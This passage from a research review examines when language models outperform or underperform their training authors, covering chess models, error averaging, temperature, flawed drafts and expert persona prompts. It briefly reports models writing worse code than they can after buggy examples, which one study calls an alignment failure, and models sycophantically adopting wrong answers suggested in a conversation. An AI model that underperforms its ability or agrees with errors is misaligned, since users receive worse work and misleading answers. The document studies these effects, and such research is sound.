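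The evidence for this explanation is thin. The comparison involves only three groups of players, and it leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. Entropy also measures how much people's moves vary, not whether the most common move is good. Alternatively, a small network that is never shown the board may be unable to play much better than 1500, whatever games it is trained on. That would also explain why two models with very different training data ended up at about the same level.

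### Which mistakes a vote removes

The bots that Stockfish played against were Maia models, an earlier example of the same effect. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained them to predict human moves, not to win. Each of the nine models was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one narrow range of ratings. The lowest range starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Unlike the models of Zhang and colleagues, a Maia model takes the board position as input. It doesn't search ahead, and it always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero.

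The developers found that every Maia model plays better than the people it learned from. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that playing the 1100 model is more like facing a committee of 1100-rated players than a single one, because the players' individual mistakes tend to average out. If this is also true of the models trained on players rated above 1500, a lack of variety among such players can't be the whole reason Zhang and colleagues' third model failed.

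The committee also has its members' shared weaknesses. When a person makes a terrible move, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues describe a position where moving a pawn to b6 is tempting but wrong. The models predict that people stop making this move at a rating of around 1500. A vote among 1100-rated players would choose it, as in the right-hand column of the table.

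CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, was surprised that weak players' mistakes were so predictable. If weaker players only made random blunders more often, a model would have no "1100-rated style" to learn. But many mistakes do seem random. *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later model that accounts for both players' ratings, reports that bad moves are generally harder to predict than good ones. Chess players therefore make both predictable and random mistakes, and a vote removes only those that differ from player to player.

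McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that the 1100 and 1900 models chose the same move in 65% of positions, so a vote among weak players often gives the same result as a vote among much stronger ones. But the 1100 model matched the choice of a strong version of Stockfish only 42% of the time, and the 1900 model only 46%. Some positions have several good moves, so the Stockfish figures understate how well the models play. Still, they are not evidence that a vote among ordinary players comes close to playing like Stockfish.

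### Learning from specialists

Abreu and colleagues call the removal of individual errors "skill denoising", and distinguish it from two other ways a model can beat its authors, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". To study them, they invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts, such as that someone called Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Simulated experts each believed some of the true facts and some false ones, and wrote paragraphs about them. The researchers then trained GPT-2, a small language model, further on these paragraphs by ordinary next-token prediction, with no reward, and tested it on completing the true facts.

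In the denoising experiment, all the experts wrote about the whole world and made independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it always chose the most probable token. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

Selection doesn't need independent errors, but it does depend on who writes about what. For two experts *a* and *b*, write *r* for an expert's expected reward on a question and *g* for the share of the texts on that question that the expert wrote. The model can beat both experts at temperature 1 only if

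average of (*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) × (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ) > 0

where the average runs over all the test questions. The product is positive when the better expert on a question also writes about it more, and negative when the worse one does.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose Ann is right about chemistry 90% of the time and history 50% of the time, while Ben is right about chemistry 10% of the time and history 60% of the time. Ann writes 60% of the texts on chemistry, and Ben writes 60% of those on history. The person who knows more about each subject writes more of the texts on it, so the condition holds. But the model would be right 58% of the time on chemistry and 56% on history, which is much worse than Ann's average of 70%. Ben's chemistry texts lower the model's accuracy more than his history texts raise it.

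Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their facts into 5,000 small subjects and giving each expert different strengths. They also varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert with 90% accuracy on one subject and 1% on another was 90 times as likely to write down a given fact from the first as one from the second, compared with about four times at the loosest. The model did better at stricter settings. With enough experts, it got nearly every fact right, even when each expert knew only 1% of them.

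Real experts probably fall well short of the strictest setting, since people often write about things they don't understand. The false facts also seem to have been random, as in the denoising experiment, so the results don't directly show that selection can overcome a misconception most writers share, which is where it would be most useful.

### Combining what different authors know

In generalization, unlike in denoising and selection, none of the authors could have given the right answer. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss. Neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned from both might work it out.

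Abreu and colleagues argue that a network will learn to combine facts in this way if doing so is simpler than memorising every combination. Memorising requires storing every combined fact in the training data, while combining requires storing only the single facts and a method of fixed size. A network biased towards simple solutions should therefore learn to combine facts once the training text contains more combined facts than single ones.

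They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Besides single facts, its training text included up to 80,000 combined facts that individual experts could have worked out from what they knew. The test used combinations that no expert could have known. The model got 34% of them right, compared with about 20% for simply guessing common answers of the right type. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised its score to 37%. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so missing facts don't explain its mistakes.

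The result was worse than the simplicity argument implies. There were 80,000 combined facts and 54,500 single ones, so a network strongly biased toward simple solutions should have learned to combine single facts reliably, unless the mechanism for combining them was itself very complex. A larger model didn't help much in preliminary tests.

Writing out the middle step helped far more. When the model named the place of death before naming that place's ruler, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns one question that no expert could answer into two, each of which some expert could answer, so the problem becomes one of selection. This result suggests that a prompted model is more likely to combine different people's knowledge successfully if it writes out its reasoning, provided each step resembles something people have written.

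*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies learners that see step-by-step solutions to the same kind of problem from people who work through it in different orders. In one example, a learner can find the hidden rule from relatively few solutions by any single thinker, but the number needed changes when the solutions come from an even mixture of thinkers. Variety that helps cancel errors in final answers could therefore make the reasoning itself harder to learn.

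None of the three modes covers discovering something new. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. No single expert knew the combined facts in their last experiment, but two experts could have worked them out in seconds by talking to each other.

### Voting on open-ended work

Denoising works best when many people answer the same question. Thousands of people have written down the boiling point of water, but perhaps nobody has written about a user's particular research problem. Even in chess, nearly every position is new after about 15 moves, so a network can benefit from a vote only by treating similar positions as the same. Zhang and colleagues examined their model's internal states and found signs that it groups positions in a meaningful way.

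This can fail in strange positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary plays legal moves to try to make a chess model reply with an illegal one. Models trained on a large set of Lichess games were surprisingly hard to fool in ordinary games, but the adversary succeeded much more often when each side began with 10 to 30 random legal moves. The paper's explanation is that the models had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, which kept them in familiar positions. A research problem nobody has worked on may be more like the strange positions than the ordinary ones.

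Open-ended questions also split the vote, because people can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose that 40% of authors give the right answer, as before, but in five equally common wordings that each start with a different word. Each of those first words has a probability of 8%. The six wrong answers each have a probability of 10% and only one wording. A program that always picks the most probable next word will now start on a wrong answer, even though the right one is four times as popular as any other.

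A user can avoid this by drawing many answers at a higher temperature and counting how many agree. Abreu and colleagues cite two studies in which voting over a model's outputs improved its performance. Voting works well when the answer is a number or a name, but not when it is a research plan, because no two plans will be the same and a person or another model would have to decide which ones share an idea. Some newer methods instead sharpen the probabilities of whole answers, which differs from lowering the temperature one token at a time.

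A more serious problem for research is that the best idea may be rare. Suppose that 60% of researchers would suggest the obvious approach and 1% would suggest a brilliant one. At temperature 1, the obvious approach is 60 times as likely as the brilliant one. At 0.5, it is 3,600 times as likely, and near zero the brilliant approach almost never appears. A user who can recognise good ideas would do better to draw many answers at temperature 1.

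Low temperature is therefore better suited to the routine parts of open-ended work than to its central ideas. Many papers use the same kinds of algebra and statistical tests, and most people who do them get them right. A model that avoided every careless mistake in a long paper would be very useful and might produce a more reliable paper than any author it learned from, though the paper's central idea would still come from somewhere else.

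The evidence from language is also much weaker than the evidence from chess. Zhang and colleagues tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the models' answers. But the answers were short phrases, and nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training text, so the test doesn't show that low temperature lets a model outperform those people. Zhang and colleagues say that their work offers no evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts.

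### What a prompt can add to the vote

Lowering the temperature changes how the program draws from the model's probabilities, but unlike conditioning, it gives the model no information about who is writing. A model that has learned from both experts and amateurs still predicts the same mixture of their answers, and the program picks the most common one.

Selection, by contrast, depends on which authors are likely to have written a text like the one in the prompt. The subject of a question is one clue, and a user can add others. Selection can therefore raise the quality of the output at temperature 1. It is the only one of the three modes that a user can bring about just by choosing the prompt. On its own, it can't make the model better than the best author on each question.

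A prompt and a low temperature can do more together than either can alone. In the invented case from the beginning, experts wrote 1% of the texts and were right 80% of the time, while everyone else was right 20% of the time. Suppose these figures hold for every question, and everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. With no clues about the author, the right answer has a probability of 20.6%, so a model near temperature zero is always wrong. One expert-like phrase in the prompt raises the probability to 40.1%, but the wrong answer is still more likely. Two phrases raise it to 77.7%, which makes the model slightly less accurate than an expert at temperature 1 but always right near temperature zero.

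The result holds only if the experts' errors are occasional slips that any of them might make on any question. If all the experts get the same fifth of the questions wrong, the model will get those wrong too, no matter how strongly the prompt points to an expert or how low the temperature is.

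## Whether models continue a text at the quality of its opening

If a few expert-like phrases can raise a predictor's accuracy, signs of a weak author should lower it. Someone who left bugs in the last three functions of a program will probably leave one in the next, so a good predictor given those three functions should tend to write a fourth with a bug, even if it could write a correct one. Researchers can test this more easily than most claims about conditioning, because they can plant the flaws themselves and count the mistakes that follow.

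### Early tests, 2021 to 2023

Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) using Codex, a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT models further on code from GitHub. The further training was also next-token prediction on human text, so Codex was still a predictor.

The researchers used 158 short programming problems, each with tests to check solutions. They wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 of the problems, such as a loop that stops one step too early. These programs often ran without errors but gave wrong answers. Before each problem, the prompt contained either three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples.

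Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Larger models are presumably better at detecting subtle bugs, which a model must do before it can use them as evidence about the author. But small models also solve few problems even after correct examples, so their performance has less room to fall. A comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. This is unsurprising for a text predictor, since a file with such a comment probably does contain bad code.

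Chen and colleagues called this an alignment failure, because the model wrote worse code than it could have. They thought it unlikely that the model did worse merely because the buggy examples were unlike its training text, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug inside the program that the model had to finish. They reversed one operator in a correct partial solution, for example by changing a plus to a minus. CodeGen-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued the correct version and 3.1% when it continued the buggy one. It did better with no partial solution than with the buggy one, passing 9.3% of the time. This drop is much harder to interpret than the one in the Codex experiment, because a program that already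 contains a wrong operator may fail however well the model writes the rest. In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in functions that were already finished, so the next function could still be correct.

Other early studies gave base models examples of a classification task with the wrong labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that this did surprisingly little harm. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% when every label was wrong, but still did better than with no examples. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) swapped the labels consistently, so that every item of one class had the same wrong label. GPT-J lost accuracy, and on most tasks the loss grew with the number of examples. The larger effect may be because a consistent swap gives the model a rule, which it can follow without inferring anything about the author's skill.

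### Three explanations and how to separate them

A bad opening can lead to a bad continuation in at least three ways. The model may infer a weak author and write as that author would. It may copy a pattern from the prompt, as it would copy a format or a turn of phrase. Or it may treat a false statement in the prompt as true and reason correctly from it. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the experiment.

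| Change to the experiment | The model infers a weak author | The model copies a pattern | False content misleads the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the errors in finished examples unrelated to the next task | New answers get worse | Similar errors return | Little effect |
| Plant one particular wrong answer | Various wrong answers | The planted answer returns | The planted answer or its consequences return |
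| Give a correct but unusual example | Little harm | The unusual feature returns | No effect |
| State that the example is wrong | Smaller effect, if this suggests a better author | Effect remains | Effect disappears |
| Raise the network's internal estimate of the author's skill | Quality recovers | Little effect | Little effect |

The Codex experiment made the first of these changes. Its result counts against the false-content explanation, because a bug in one function gives no false information about the next. It doesn't fully distinguish the weak-author explanation from copying, since a model could learn from three examples that loops in this file stop one step early.

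The best evidence that a predictor can estimate the skill of a text's author comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in 16 million game records, without giving it the players' ratings. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then averaged the internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players to get a "skill vector" that he could add to the network's internal state while it played.

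| Opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 random moves first | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The figures are the network's win rates against Stockfish's weakest level, which has a rating of about 1300. After 20 random moves, the network won far fewer games, and adding the vector recovered half of the loss. The positions were of the same kind with or without the vector, so their strangeness alone can't explain the whole drop. The vector did little from the normal start, which suggests that it doesn't improve the network's play in all positions. Karvonen offers a low estimate of the players' skill as only one potential explanation. The vector might instead push the network toward good moves directly, without changing any estimate of their skill.

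*Chessformer* (2026) reports that showing a model earlier positions helps it predict human moves, especially those of weaker players. The paper explains that these positions probably carry information about the player.

There is much clearer evidence of copying in language models. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven small post-trained models graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, after a conversation in which the assistant had already given a randomly chosen wrong answer. A model that had merely inferred a weak author would spread its mistakes over the three wrong options, with about a third on the planted one if all three were equally tempting. After ten repetitions of the planted answer, it made up 75% to 99% of each model's mistakes.

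Models can also copy a solution that has no errors. Nam and colleagues showed larger models a correct but odd solution to a programming problem, a table of every possible input and its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had earlier solved the problem more sensibly, but after seeing the table it repeated it exactly.

Models also keep copying from a flawed draft after a warning. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a failed solution, told them it was wrong, and warned them against copying its answer. Accuracy still fell on most tasks. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the new solutions were closer in structure to the failed one than solutions written from scratch were.

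False content sometimes misleads models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted one step in a correct chain of reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, corrected it in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45.3%.

But a model often fails to correct an error that it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models miss mistakes in their own output but catch the same kind of mistake when it comes from someone else. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the mistake often prompts a correction. A text predictor should behave this way, because a person who has just written a mistake usually hasn't noticed it, while a person who writes "But" may be about to fix it. A model that believed the false statement should miss it whoever wrote it.

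Earlier errors can also make a model less accurate when there is no particular answer to copy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had post-trained models keep a running total, adding one number per turn, and varied how many of the earlier totals in the record were wrong. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. The score depended only on whether the latest addition was right, so an earlier wrong total didn't by itself make the next turn wrong. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a drift toward a personality that makes errors. This is close to inferring a weak author, though a model could also learn that totals in this conversation tend to be wrong without representing anyone who writes them, which would have much the same effect for a user.

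The weak-author explanation best fits the Codex, chess and running-total results, while copying explains most of the recent results on reasoning and multiple-choice questions. In ordinary use, both explanations probably apply when a model continues a flawed draft.

### Ability held back, and the cost of human drafts

A network can produce a poor continuation even when it contains what it needs for a good one. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, showed this with the chess model Maia-2, which takes the player's rating as an input and so doesn't have to infer it. They collected over a million positions in which the model blunders when given a low rating and chooses the best move when given a high one. Linear classifiers could read 172 facts about the board, such as which pieces were under threat, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, whatever the rating.

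They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, the share of these positions in which the model found the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Part of this gain may be specific to the training, because each retrained layer was trained on a single theme and did much worse on others. Still, the internal state contained most of the information needed for strong play even when the model was playing badly. *Overthinking the Truth* found something similar in base models given examples with wrong labels. Reading an answer from an earlier layer gave better accuracy than running the whole network, as if the later layers had overridden a better answer.

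For anyone trying to get good work from a predictor, this is encouraging. Codex wrote worse code with no examples than with three correct ones, so its default output was below what it could do, and a user could improve it just by supplying better code to continue. (The examples also showed the model what kind of answer to give, which may account for some of the improvement.)

The same tendency is a problem for people who want help with unfinished work, because most drafts are of ordinary quality. A researcher who asks a base model to continue half a proof gives it evidence that the author is at the researcher's own level, along with the researcher's mistakes. The researcher may do better to delete the draft and state only the problem, as CodeGen-2B did better without the buggy code. Repairing the draft can be better still. Dinh and colleagues found the line most likely to contain a bug by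 looking for tokens that a model had given a low probability. They had another model rewrite that line, then had CodeGen-2B finish the program. CodeGen-2B's pass rate rose from 3.1% to 24.9%, still less than half its rate with correct code.

Feeding a model its own drafts can cause the same problem. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI reasoning model, repeatedly revise its previous answer, and its accuracy fell with each round. Its accuracy rose when they instead sampled separate answers and took a majority vote, since no answer could influence another.

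### How far post-training weakens the effect

Instruction tuning alone seems to make little difference. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that contradicted what they had learned. Most base models followed the prompt as often as their tuned versions or somewhat more often, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1% more than its base model did. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B already had the mechanism for agreeing with a wrong answer stated in the prompt. Instruction tuning more than doubled the effect of the ten early components that contributed most.

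Reinforcement learning on reasoning does more to stop models from continuing earlier errors, though not reliably. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were not affected by earlier wrong totals when they reasoned before answering, while larger models that answered directly still were. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained the Qwen3 models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or because the system removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), planted errors lowered the success of models with more than 30 billion parameters by an average of 41.7%, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered far better.

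Cheng and colleagues tested reasoning models on harder problems and found large differences between the models. The table shows their average results on problems from four mathematics competitions, first with no draft and then with one wrong draft and instructions to check it.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
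| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The strongest models lost two or three percentage points, and the weakest of these models lost two thirds of its accuracy. The wrong drafts came from open-weight models, such as Qwen3-32B, that scored lower than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on these problems, so the drafts may have been easier for those two to reject than mistakes typical of models at their own level.

Errors earlier in a conversation can also make strong commercial models less accurate. Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's own earlier reply.

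They also tried training small models to resist wrong suggestions. Qwen2.5-3B got 71.6% of a set of science questions right when the user suggested a wrong answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions lowered this to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning with wrong suggestions added to the prompts raised it to 91.5%. The benefit was much smaller in some other cases, and the training didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes.

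## How much is gained by prompting for an expert

If flawed text in a prompt can lower the quality of a model's work, naming an expert might raise it. An expert persona prompt attributes the answer to an expert, usually with a line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist" before the question. Most controlled studies of these prompts used post-trained models. They found that personas often make open-ended answers more detailed and professional, but rarely make factual answers more accurate.

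### Factual questions

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas in nine post-trained models on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers subjects from law to physics. The personas, each worded in four ways, included 112 occupations, along with roles such as "mother" and "friend".

No persona did significantly better than asking the question alone, and some did worse. Personas that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than personas that didn't. Telling the model "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer", although it gives the model little information about who is answering.

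Accuracy was significantly higher when Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 162 personas for each question after seeing the results. This doesn't show that the right persona makes a model more knowledgeable, because 162 random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer too. Programs that tried to predict the best persona did little better than picking one at random, and for one model they did worse.

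In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. *Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report by Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School, also concluded that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy.

### Writing, reasoning and advice

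Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to open-ended questions out of ten. Long expert personas raised scores for writing and role-play, as well as for extracting information from a text (by 0.65 points), science and engineering (0.60) and reasoning (0.40). They lowered scores by 0.65 points in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. In one example, the model Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, and correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. When given the persona of a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, although there is only one.

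Their explanation is that personas help with style and format, which models learn in post-training, but interfere with the knowledge and logic learned in pretraining. This fits the writing and coding scores but doesn't easily explain why reasoning improved while mathematics got slightly worse.

A persona can change a model's answers while barely changing their average score. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and another model grade the answers out of five. The average was 4.390 with no persona and 4.382 with a carefully matched specialist persona. But the specialist's answers scored higher for depth of expertise (3.92 against 3.64) and lower for clarity (4.55 against 4.90), with almost no change in accuracy. The specialist did slightly better on requests for advice, such as about chest pain,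 and slightly worse on requests to explain a concept.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, and wrote a second version of each without the role. Both versions contained the same specific instructions, such as to use no commas. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns. A language model graded the depth of the answers from 1 to 5, and a program checked whether the answers followed the instructions. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

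| Model | Depth without persona | Depth with persona | Followed instructions without persona | Followed instructions with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% |

One user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model wrote only the pattern. When told to act as an "analyst", it added an explanation and a note that the pattern contained no commas, but the response broke the user's rule by including four commas.

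The persona sometimes improved the substance of an answer. A request for code to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries got a generic answer. When the user added "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. But the evidence on whether personas generally make answers more accurate is mixed. When four models graded the same 200 pairs of conversations, two rated the content slightly more accurate with personas and two rated it less accurate.

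Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the rest of the prompt. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that some differences between prompts for writing code were not statistically significant. When the prompt also contained three fixed examples, more elaborate instructions multiplied the odds of correct Java code by 2.17 to 5.38. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often helped or made no difference, and occasionally made performance worse. Irrelevant details such as names or colours frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. An author's favourite colour would hardly affect an ideal predictor, so some of the effects of personas probably come from models' sensitivity to wording.

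### "Let's think step by step"

Other short prompts once made a much bigger difference. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" improved answers to a wide range of questions. That year, Zhou and colleagues used an automatic search to find effective instructions. Both papers tested models that often answered without reasoning unless the prompt told them to, so their scores are now out of date.

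Hubinger and colleagues think a prompt of this kind does two things. It makes the model more likely to predict a good reasoner, and it splits a hard prediction into easier ones, which gives the model more computation. A proof that begins with careful definitions, for example, is presumably more likely to come from a good mathematician. They also say any detailed prompt might help by making the format and the author's voice clear, so that the model can use less of its capacity on predicting synonyms and punctuation and more on the content.

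The old prompt "Let's think step by step" adds little to more recent models, even those without special training in reasoning. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Their five OpenAI models and four largest open-weight models averaged 86.5% with the plain question, 86.3% with the old prompt, and 87.1% with an expert role combined with an instruction to think step by step. Even this small gain may be overstated, because they chose the roles for the larger OpenAI models by testing all the roles on GPT-4o mini with the same benchmarks.

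Khan and colleagues also report improvements of up to 44 percentage points, but the largest one is doubtful. On algebra questions with five options, Gemma 3 12B scored 23% with "Let's think step by step" and 67% with an expert role. Guessing would score about 20%, yet the same model got over 85% of the GSM8K math problems right with either prompt. The grading program looked for the first suitable answer in the output, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it may have misread answers in some formats. On another multiple-choice test, the step-by-step prompt seemed to lower the same model's score from 85% to 33%.

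Reinforcement learning has trained current reasoning models to write out their reasoning without being told to, so instructing them to do it is mostly redundant.

### Separating a better author from more computation

One way to separate the effect of an expert cue from the effect of longer reasoning is to give a model the same problems with and without the cue, and stop its reasoning after the same number of tokens. If the model is still more accurate with the cue, extra length can't be the reason. Varying the limit without the cue shows how much the extra computation contributes. Real experts may write longer answers, so forcing equal lengths can remove part of what makes the expert version better.

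Ji and colleagues made such a comparison after the fact. Personas made the Qwen models write more and raised their depth scores by 0.97 points on average. Among pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 20%, the gain was 0.46 points. A statistical adjustment for length put it at 0.36, so more than a third of the gain remained. The size of the gain also depends on the grader. On the 200 pairs that several models graded, the gain in depth was 0.35 points when Qwen's own model graded them, but only 0.05 when Claude Opus 4.8 did.

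An irrelevant persona is another useful control, because it makes the prompt longer without suggesting the right kind of expert. Hu and colleagues tried this with two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Every persona improved the models' answers in reasoning, coding and science, and experts matched to the question did no better than random personas. A better implied author therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the longer prompt triggering more reasoning, though they didn't compare outputs of equal length.

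*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) has the best test of this kind on base models. It supplied the first two tokens of the answer, with no mention of an expert, and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". They raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

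The opening also increased the average response length from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length alone can't explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues cut off the responses at various lengths and scored them again. The opening gave better results at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward, and matched the model with reinforcement learning while using about half as many tokens. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as "Okay" did, but did worse than no opening.

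### Why two tokens can do more than a job title

Olmo's developers had published its training data, so Wang and colleagues could look for the reason. Mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, included synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, and 83% of these began with "Okay". To test whether this was the cause, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and repeated a shorter version of mid-training. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% with the original data. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" similarly made "Think duck duck goose" as effective as the usual instruction.

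This is what you would expect if the model uses the opening to infer what kind of document it is continuing. After the best openings, the model's internal states also became more similar to those for the reasoning examples. And the opening helped only near the start. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the first or second paragraph, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 38% with no insertion. When they inserted it at later paragraphs, accuracy was between 23% and 30%. By then, the model may already have had too much evidence that it was writing another kind of document.

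The word "Okay" isn't a sign of skill in itself, but in Olmo's training data it was closely tied to careful problem-solving. An expert persona may be a much weaker clue, since all sorts of people claim to be experts. The "Okay" result is good evidence that conditioning can bring out hidden ability in a base model. It is weaker evidence about models trained only on human writing, because the reasoning examples in Olmo's data were synthetic.

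### What a null result on a chatbot leaves open

An expert persona could fail to help a chatbot because post-training has already made the chatbot answer as an expert would. In the earlier invented case, where experts are right 80% of the time, one expert-like phrase raised accuracy from 20.6% to 40.1%. If post-training has already raised the probability of an expert author to 97%, the same phrase raises accuracy only from 78.2% to just under 80%, even though it is equally informative in both cases.

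Wang and colleagues saw something similar during training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Olmo's probability of starting with the useful opening from 14% to 65%. For Qwen3-14B, where the useful opening was "Alright" and a comma, the probability rose from 4% to 58%. The trained models differed from the base models mostly in their first two tokens. Supplying the opening gave a large advantage at first, but the advantage shrank as ordinary reinforcement learning caught up. Testing the opening only on the trained model might therefore have suggested that it had almost no effect.

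This also supports Hubinger and colleagues' guess that further training mainly targets abilities a model already has, at least for these two models and this kind of problem.

But Hu and colleagues found that models with more training in following system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona, so post-training doesn't simply make models indifferent to personas. Such a model may treat "You are a physicist" as an instruction to sound like a physicist, whereas a base model would treat it as evidence about where the text came from. If so, experiments on chatbots are a poor guide to base models even when personas have an effect.

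A persona may also add little on MMLU. A list of exam questions with answers probably comes from an answer key, and answer keys are usually right, so even a base model may predict a reliable author's answers without a persona. None of these studies ran the more informative experiment, which would give base models open problems and compare an expert's name with other signs of expertise, such as a well-written first page, in prompts of equal length. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy ones.

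### Closer to the model's own best

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) shows that a prompt can help much more when it contains an expert's knowledge. A model passed 9 of 40 proof tasks with either the basic prompt or the general advice a student might give. It passed 22 when the prompt explained how the problem had been constructed and gave a strategy for solving it. In one type of task, the student's prompt suggested looking for an invariant, a property that stays the same under certain changes. The expert's prompt specified which local structure to recover and what to compute from it, so a person who can write such a prompt has already done part of the work.

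None of these studies shows a prompt making a model better than the best human. They compare a model with the same model under another prompt, or with a version that has had more training, and they don't give the same tasks to human experts. The neuroscience models in BrainBench beat experts, and their prompts described them as neuroscientists, but we would need to know how well they did without that description to credit it for the result.

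The largest gain raised Olmo from 42% to 78%, roughly the level that reinforcement learning reached from the same starting point. Better openings seem unlikely to raise it much further, because the one Wang and colleagues chose scored within 1.1 percentage points of the best of the 500 they tried. They chose it without looking at the correct answers, by picking the opening that made the model's answers agree with each other most often.

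## What happens when a prompt asks for higher quality than the training data contain

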